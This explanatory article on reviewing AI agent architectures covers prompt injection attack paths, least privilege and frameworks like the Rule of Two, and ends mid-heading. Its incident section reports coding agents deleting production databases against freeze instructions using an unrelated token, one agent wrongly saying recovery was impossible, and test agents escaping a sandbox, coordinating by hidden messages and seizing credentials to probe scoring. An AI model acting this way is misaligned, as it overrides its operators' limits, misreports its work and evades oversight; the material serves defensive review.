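# Architecture review of AI agents: how autonomy, powerful actions and standing access create attack paths

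## What does an architecture review of an AI agent examine?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, and reads the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort mail and handle purchases. An architecture review systematically examines such a system's components, data flows, permissions and controls to find how someone could make the agent do harm. Reviewers do this before launch and again whenever the design changes. Most of a reviewer's questions concern how far the agent acts without human approval, how much damage its actions can do, and what access it holds permanently.

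### One pass through the agent loop

Suppose an accounts clerk has an email assistant that can call three functions, known as tools, to search the mailbox, open a message and send mail. The clerk asks it when a supplier's invoice is due, and that request is the goal. The software around the model then builds the context, which is the text the model will work from. It consists of the company's general instructions, a description of each tool, the clerk's request and perhaps notes from earlier sessions.

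The model processes the context and produces more text, which may be a final answer or a request to call a tool with specific arguments, such as a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The model only produces text, so ordinary software runs the search with whatever credentials the agent holds and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces a request to open a message. The software opens the message and adds it to the context too. On the third pass, the model produces the final answer, which is that the invoice is due on Friday.

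The supplier's message now sits in the same text as the clerk's request. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), trusted instructions and outside data become a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between them. Conventional software keeps code strictly apart from data, but an agent's context has no enforced equivalent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of the resulting attacks. A line in the supplier's message asking for the last ten invoices to go to a new address can therefore shape the next tool call. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), such a line can change which tool the model picks, the arguments it supplies, or how it interprets earlier results.

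### The basic terms

This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the text arrives in a web page, email, document or tool result that the agent fetches during its normal work. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. Untrusted input is any content in the context that an outsider could have written or altered, which for the email assistant means every incoming message.

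A planted instruction does not always work, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A reviewer can say a good deal about presence, because the design determines who can write into the context. It is much harder to predict whether the model will follow the instruction in a given case.

The confused deputy problem predates AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

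Like the compiler, an agent with its own account can be asked to use its rights for people who have fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. When a malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

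The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. A calendar bot meets this standard if it can see only the requesting user's meetings, not everybody's. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a stricter standard, in which developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity, and the permissions change as the task does.

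That stricter version rules out most standing access, meaning permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it. The alternative is just-in-time access, which the system grants for one task and then withdraws. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), from a company that sells identity software, contrasts a role that can read every database with a token that can query a single dataset for fifteen minutes.

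A powerful action is one that can cause serious loss, disclose data, or change a system in a way that is hard to undo. Sending mail to outsiders counts, even though it seems routine. An attack path is a chain of steps from something an attacker controls to a harm the attacker wants. For example, a stranger emails the clerk, and the assistant opens the message, follows the instruction inside it, searches for bank details and mails them out. Blast radius is the most damage that can result if an attacker takes over one component or that component makes a mistake. Here it covers everything in the mailbox, plus anything colleagues might do because they trust a message from the clerk's address.

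### Agency and autonomy

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (November 2025), a framework from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, distinguishes agency from autonomy, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Agency is the range of actions an agent is allowed and able to take, including which systems it can reach, which operations it can perform and what it can modify. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without human approval.

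A database agent that can alter or delete any table, but waits for an engineer to approve each command, has a lot of agency and very little autonomy. An agent that reads the server logs every night and posts a summary to one internal page, without anyone checking it, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Permissions and boundaries limit agency, while approval steps and monitoring limit autonomy. A reviewer who knows only that a person approves every command still doesn't know what the database credentials would allow if that person approved one without reading it.

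AWS's definitions separate agency from autonomy more clearly than the rest of its framework does. AWS describes an agent with full agency as one that can determine for itself how to reach a goal, which sounds like autonomy. The two properties also rise together across its four scopes, so the database agent has no obvious place. Asking about each property separately is safer.

### How a review differs from an evaluation or a penetration test

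In an architecture review, the reviewer works from the design and asks what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. This requires neither a running system nor a successful attack. A model evaluation, by contrast, runs a model or agent through a set of test cases and measures its behaviour, such as the share of planted instructions it follows. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a running system.

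An old argument supports reviewing an agent's architecture even when its tests look good. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Design errors that open an unwanted route also tend to go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try those routes. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently while under evaluation.

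A design can sometimes give a firmer answer. In a separate post, AWS recommends putting deterministic controls outside the agent to govern which tools it can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach, and states that manipulating the model cannot bypass them. This is true only if the controls are well built. If the email assistant has no tool that sends mail and no other way to send it, no injected text will make it send any. But Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (June 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool that let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it. Even a boundary that holds does not prevent misuse of the tools and data inside it.

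A reviewer can't tell from a diagram how often attacks on the model will succeed, or whether the software matches the diagram. The six agencies recommend evaluations, red teaming (staged attacks by a friendly team) and penetration tests as well as threat modelling (listing, during design, who might attack a system and how).

The agencies want threat modelling while an organisation is still planning the deployment, and regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures after that. Hardy's compiler shows why one review at launch is not enough. The code that wrote its debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. The agencies describe a similar problem with a fictional purchasing agent whose owners check its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and an attacker who compromises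 one low-risk tool in its workflow gains the power to modify contracts and approve payments. A new tool, data source or model, a wider credential, or a looser approval rule is a reason to reopen the review.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Five documents are enough to start the review. If the team cannot produce one of them, its absence is a finding. The right-hand column shows what each one contains for the clerk's email assistant.

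| Document | What it records | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | Every source that feeds the context, every place the agent can write or send to, and who controls each | Mail comes in from anyone and can go out to anyone |
| Tool list | Each function, its supplier and version, and what its arguments allow | Search, open, send; "send" accepts any address |
| Credential list | Each key, token or account, what it unlocks and when it expires | One token for the whole mailbox, with no expiry date |
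| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person, who that person is, and what enforces the wait | None |
| Named owner | The person who answers for the risk and can switch the agent off | Head of accounts |

Much of this overlaps with what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already tell organisations to maintain. They recommend a trusted registry of agents, an approved list of tools and versions, and policies that define who owns the risk. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They also advise periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running. The same check is useful for all five documents, since each records what the team believes about the system.

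Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that each permission in a chain can look harmless while together they create a risk that no permission-by-permission review would catch. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

### The main guidance

Two documents supply most of the shared vocabulary. The six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The United States contributed two, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency.) They sort the risks into five categories:

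- privilege: the agent holds more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity
- design and configuration: for example, a system that checks permissions once at start-up and never again
- behaviour: the agent pursues a goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it
- structure: faults spread through connected agents, tools and data
- accountability: nobody can reconstruct why an action happened or who answers for it

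The categories overlap. For example, the agencies list the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, although the agent's permissions made the deletion possible. Overall, they advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The agencies also hold that organisations should handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of setting up a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks and so face many of the same threats as other IT, which means established practices such as access management and incident response still apply. The history of the confused deputy and of least privilege supports this view. In the same document, the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always suit autonomous agents, and that security tools and standards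 for agents are immature. An existing security team is therefore probably best placed to do the review, but its current checklist will not cover everything.

The other document is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a community best known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP (2025) released it on 10 December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

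Auth0 presents the list as ranked from most to least critical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses it only as an index of mechanisms, and its data suggest that this is the better use. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 carry more than one code. An incident usually involves several entries, so a team that checks the ten entries one at a time can easily miss how one leads to another.

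OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The name is confusing because, in AWS's terms, the principle mostly limits autonomy rather than agency. For the email assistant, least privilege would mean removing its permanent token for the whole mailbox, while least agency would mean requiring it to ask the clerk before it sends anything.

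## Why do autonomy, powerful actions and standing access together open an attack path?

To misuse someone else's agent, an attacker needs influence over what it does, authority it already holds, an action that causes harm, and no effective check before that action runs. Prompt injection can provide the influence, standing access provides the authority, and powerful actions make the harm possible. Autonomy means nobody gets a chance to refuse the action. When all four conditions hold, the attacker only has to find wording that the agent will act on.

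*Twin Agent* (2026) writes the influence step as an equation. An agent with no defences chooses its action at time t as A_t = π(T, U, I_t), where T is the trusted text, such as system instructions and tool descriptions, U is the untrusted text, I_t is the session history so far, and π is the rule the agent uses to choose its next step from these inputs. Because U is an input to π, whoever writes U can influence every action, to a degree that depends on the model and the attack. The effects A_t can have depend on the agent's tools and credentials, which a designer can limit without improving the model.

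### The procurement agent with one factor missing

The purchasing agent that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe has all four. An organisation lets it handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence on its own and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. An attacker who compromises one of its low-risk tools can use carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

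The agencies use the case to illustrate excessive privilege and the confused deputy problem. They do not consider how the case would change if one factor were missing, but this is easy to work out.

Without autonomy, the agent still prepares payments, but a finance officer has to release each one. The officer will catch the false payment by comparing the bank details with the supplier's file, but probably not by reading only the agent's summary, because the attacker can influence the summary too. The contracts stay exposed unless edits to them also need approval.

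Without powerful actions, the agent can draft an approval or look up a contract but can't approve or edit anything, so if an attacker fools it, the result is a bad draft. This works only if software enforces the limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a gateway between the model and its tools assemble the tool list from what the task requires, regardless of the tool names the model produces. Instructing the model never to approve payments is much weaker, because that instruction is only text in the same context as the attacker's, and the model may follow the attacker's instead. Sending email is also a powerful action, so an agent that can still email vendors could send a contract to the wrong one.

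Removing standing access is a less complete defence because it narrows the attack path without closing it. Suppose the organisation uses just-in-time access, issuing a credential for one supplier and one invoice when a purchase comes up and withdrawing it afterwards. The compromised tool gains the attacker nothing on a day with no purchases, but during a purchase the agent holds real authority and the attacker can try to redirect that payment. The attacker only needs the agent to have authority at the moment it follows the malicious instructions, and standing access guarantees that it will.

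The agencies do not specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's privileges, so a reviewer has to find out. If the tool only returns text for the model to read, everything above applies. If the tool runs with the agent's credential, the attacker can use that credential directly, without manipulating the model. An approval step inside the payment system would stop this, but one inside the agent's software would not.

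### Excessive agency

OWASP covers much of the same ground under the name excessive agency, in its list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP gives three root causes:

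- excessive functionality: a tool does more than the job needs, such as a document reader that can also delete
- excessive permissions: the account behind the tool can do too much, such as a database login meant for reading that can also insert, update and delete
- excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval

The same causes appear in *LLM08*, the entry in the first version of the list, and remain in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

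OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email through a plugin that can also send email. This leaves the assistant open to the same attack as the clerk's email assistant. The developer could use a plugin that only reads mail, log in with a read-only token, or make the user press "send" on every draft. The first two are worth combining because they fail in different circumstances. If the plugin's maker later adds a sending function, the read-only token will still block it. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that limit the damage but don't prevent the attack.

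OWASP's three causes concern how much access an agent has more than how long that access lasts. None of them covers a narrow, read-only token that never expires. In a ReversingLabs article on the 2026 list, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, argues that an agent's credential should give access only to what the agent strictly needs, expire quickly and be revocable.

In that edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on public incident records. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. This is reasonable evidence that systems with too much power cause trouble, but weaker evidence that attackers are behind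 it, because OWASP's definition also covers plain malfunctions. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried.

Not everyone wants less agency. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. Maccherone also argues that nobody can approve behaviour in advance when an agent generates it afresh on each run, and prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This argument has some merit for an agent that repairs software, where engineers can usually reverse a bad change, but it is weaker for the procurement agent because the money may be gone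 before any feedback arrives. Permission limits also don't require anyone to predict an agent's behaviour, since they apply whatever the agent tries.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, offers a narrower test that is easier to apply. It names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A single connector can provide all three. For example, one for GitHub could read public issues, read private code and publish changes.

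Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this kind of leak. Almost all the vendors fixed it promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes are good practical evidence for removing one factor, because they did not depend on making the model harder to fool. They don't help people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor controls the combined system.

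The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the procurement agent to pay a false invoice does not need to extract any data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to other harms. The format comes from a 2019 rule for the code of Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had noted as similar to the trifecta. Chromium's programmers may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule is that, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

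- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the agent's context, such as a file or a payment record. A new session starts with a fresh context.

Meta's example, Email-Bot, reads incoming mail and the existing inbox, and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Without A, the bot would process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Without B, it would have no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. Without C, it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

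These options are not equally practical. An assistant that ignores strangers misses much of what arrives in an inbox, and it still trusts messages from a friend's hijacked account. An assistant with no private data cannot manage the user's mail. Most email assistants will therefore have to restrict C.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta holds that the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent should also lose the power to alter internal records, which Meta's example does not mention, because any planted instruction remains in the context after the switch.

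Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or lesser effects of injection such as misinformation in an answer. A design can also satisfy the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and concedes that it is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

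### The objection to the Rule of Two

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but found a flaw in it. Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input (A) with the power to change state (C), but he pointed out that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

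Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule but makes it harder to use. For example, an agent that answers comments on a company's public page reads text from strangers and posts replies but holds no private data, so a quick reviewer would mark it A and C and pass it. An attacker could still make it post a fraudulent link under the company's name. On Ayzenberg's reading, the company's account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That is the right answer, but the reviewer has to recognise the possible harm before classifying the account. Because anything worth protecting from alteration counts as sensitive, the test for this kind of harm is whether an outsider can influence the agent and whether the agent can change something that matters.

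The rule also covers only one agent at a time. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies it to a team of payment agents and finds that the team can break the rule even where an agent passes on its own, because text moves between agents. Its check traces those movements to find agents that can change state and that receive both private data and text from outsiders, whether directly or through other agents. The procurement scenario has the same weakness, since other agents implicitly trust the procurement agent's actions.

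The three frameworks line up with the four requirements as follows.

| Framework | Influence | Authority | Harmful action | No effective stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Any malfunction, hostile or not | Excessive permissions | Excessive functionality | Excessive autonomy |
| Lethal trifecta | Untrusted content | Access to private data | External communication | Not covered |
| Rule of Two | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive systems or private data | Changing state or communicating externally | Supervision if all three are present |

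None of them asks directly how long the agent's access lasts. Meta's limit to a single session comes closest.

### Why a small chance of success is enough

Duration matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

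1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. Willison makes this point by calling 99% a failing grade in application security. If a better model cuts p to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% for a hundred attempts but is again 63% for a thousand. If the model is ten times harder to fool, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and sending more messages may take little money or effort.

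The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts violate these assumptions, so the formula can overstate or understate the chance of success. Suppose the average is 1% because one deployment in a hundred always obeys a certain message and the others never do. Sending that message a hundred times to one randomly chosen deployment still gives a 1% chance of success. More generally, when p differs between targets, using the average p in the formula overstates the average chance of success. A defender who notices the fifth attempt and blocks the sender also keeps n small.

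Attackers who learn from earlier attempts, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If that chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, ten attempts succeed about 43% of the time, compared with just under 10% if it stays at 1%. Such learning is realistic. Willison describes work by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences. The 63% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows why a low success rate in a single-attempt test doesn't justify leaving a damaging action unguarded.

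### What standing access adds

Standing access can raise n. Suppose an attacker can get the procurement agent to read twenty messages a day, each with a 1% chance of triggering a false payment. If the agent can always make payments, the attacker has a hundred chances in a five-day week, and the formula gives a 63% probability of at least one false payment. If the payment credential instead exists only during a Friday run, in which the agent reads ten of the attacker's messages, the attacker has ten chances and the probability falls to just under 10%.

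This reduction in the attacker's chances depends on two details of the design. The Friday run has to start with a fresh context, or an instruction from Monday may still be in the context when the agent receives the credential. The agent also has to do most of its reading without the credential. An email assistant that receives a new mail token for every task, and reads strangers' mail in every task, gives the attacker as many chances as before.

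The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. A thief can use a permanent key until someone notices and revokes it, while a fifteen-minute token soon expires.

Broad standing access also lets an attacker do more with a single compromise. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper privilege review and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions and calls account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Weak separation between the agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing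 and refunds. If the system had checked each request and isolated the agents, the attacker would have had access to far less.

### Where the argument needs qualifying

An agent can do harm with no attacker involved. OWASP lists hallucination among the triggers of excessive agency, and the six agencies describe an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Filtering untrusted input doesn't prevent such harm, but removing the tool, narrowing the credential or requiring approval still helps. The repeated-attempts formula also applies, with tasks in place of attacks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a harmful mistake on each purchase, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one in its first thousand purchases. Mistakes don't adapt as attackers do, but a design fault may cause the same mistake every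 time.

A tool that seems to be read-only can also send data out. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to the server. An attacker who controls the server can have the agent add a stolen password to the address, then read the password in the server's log. Willison warns that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can leak data in the same way. OWASP's read-only mail token would stop the assistant from forwarding messages but not from leaking data in these ways. *ROPE* (2026) addresses this in its definitions by counting any tool that sends data out as state-changing, not read-only. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has a practical restriction that lets it open addresses returned by trusted sources but not addresses it has constructed itself.

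Teams often reduce one of these factors and then treat it as gone. Suppose the procurement agent needs approval only for payments above £1,000. That prevents a single large theft, but an attacker who can trigger twenty payments of £1,000 a day can still steal £20,000 a day. As with OWASP's rate limits, a cap on the daily total would not prevent theft, but it would let the organisation decide in advance how much it could lose before someone checks.

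## How have real deployments failed?

The procurement agent is fictional, but the six failures below are real. One began with a malicious email and another with stolen credentials. The other four involved no outside attacker: two coding agents deleted live databases, a large group of agents broke out of a test, and a personal assistant cheated a booking system.

### A malicious email to Microsoft's Copilot

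Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this material by sending a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. In their case study, also titled *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack combined several bypasses, including one that got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injected instructions.

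EchoLeak was a proven attack path in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker needed no account, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that no attacker had obtained customer data.

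All three factors were present. Copilot could read private company data whenever it ran, nobody checked what it retrieved or wrote, and its answers could carry data out of the company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as an extended version of the familiar method of leaking data through a web address. This way out is easy to miss because Copilot didn't need a tool for sending mail, so a list of its tools would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have had to ask whether anything in an answer could make the employee's software contact an outside server.

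### Stolen keys to a website chatbot

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For this, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one service use another on a business's behalf without a password.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* gives the company's explanation of how the tokens were stolen. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connected systems. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

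The thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Their employer, Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). An intruder logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent much of the next two days counting records and learning how its support team worked. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. The company reconstructed the theft from other logs.

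Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift. Salesloft did not mention in its notice that someone had already stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

The damage could have spread much further, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. In the stolen text, Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to its services. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials they could use to enter other systems.

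The thieves used the tokens directly and did not need to deceive a language model. The chatbot's degree of autonomy therefore made no difference, and their queries would have bypassed any approval step inside Drift. Standing access and the power to export records in bulk were enough for the theft.

Short-lived access tokens might not have helped much either. According to The Hacker News, the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. A company reviewing Drift should have asked where the supplier kept its tokens and what a stranger could do with them from another computer. It should also have asked why a chatbot for website visitors needed a credential that could read every support case.

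### Two coding agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the live production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

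The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically".

Nine months later, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses and already had separate environments. Its founder describes the accident at length in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the accident to 24 April 2026.

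PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

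PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting production data. Railway's API carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it from backups it keeps elsewhere, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab.

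Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane complains that every Railway token has complete authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project did exist, but concedes that Railway's process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Both are partly right. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed a token restricted to one kind of operation, such as editing domains, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted in that way.

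Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible account that may not describe what led to the action. The request the agent sent and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence, and the customer and the host agree on both.

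The Replit and PocketOS incidents both involved all three factors and no attacker. In both, the rule against destructive changes was only text for the model to read. Replit's design let a development agent reach production data, so a reviewer could have found the fault by asking which database the agent's login could access. At PocketOS, nobody had intended the agent to have the token, so a list of the credentials the team had assigned to it would not have revealed the problem. It would have been more useful to check what the most powerful credential on that computer could do.

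Railway's fix suggests also asking whether every route to an action has the same safeguards. Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API. It now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

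OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents found they could leave messages for one another in the package service, and later that they could reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing. The people handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

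*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used publicly exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. By 19 July other agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

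Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although OpenAI (2026) had originally described the break-in as an attempt to get the answers. Most already had the right answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

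The agents had complete autonomy, could run code and were skilled at finding flaws in software. Standing access fits this case less well, because OpenAI had given the agents very little. They obtained most of their access as they went, starting with a package service that had a permanent connection to the internet. A reviewer would have done better to ask what the agents could reach if they took control of that service, because someone who checked only the agents' own permissions might well have approved the design.

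A second question is who was responsible for stopping the evaluation when warnings appeared, and what evidence would have made them do it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI made it after the breach, when it knew what to look for. It still shows that a useful control existed and that nobody had switched it on for these tests.

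### The gym waiting list

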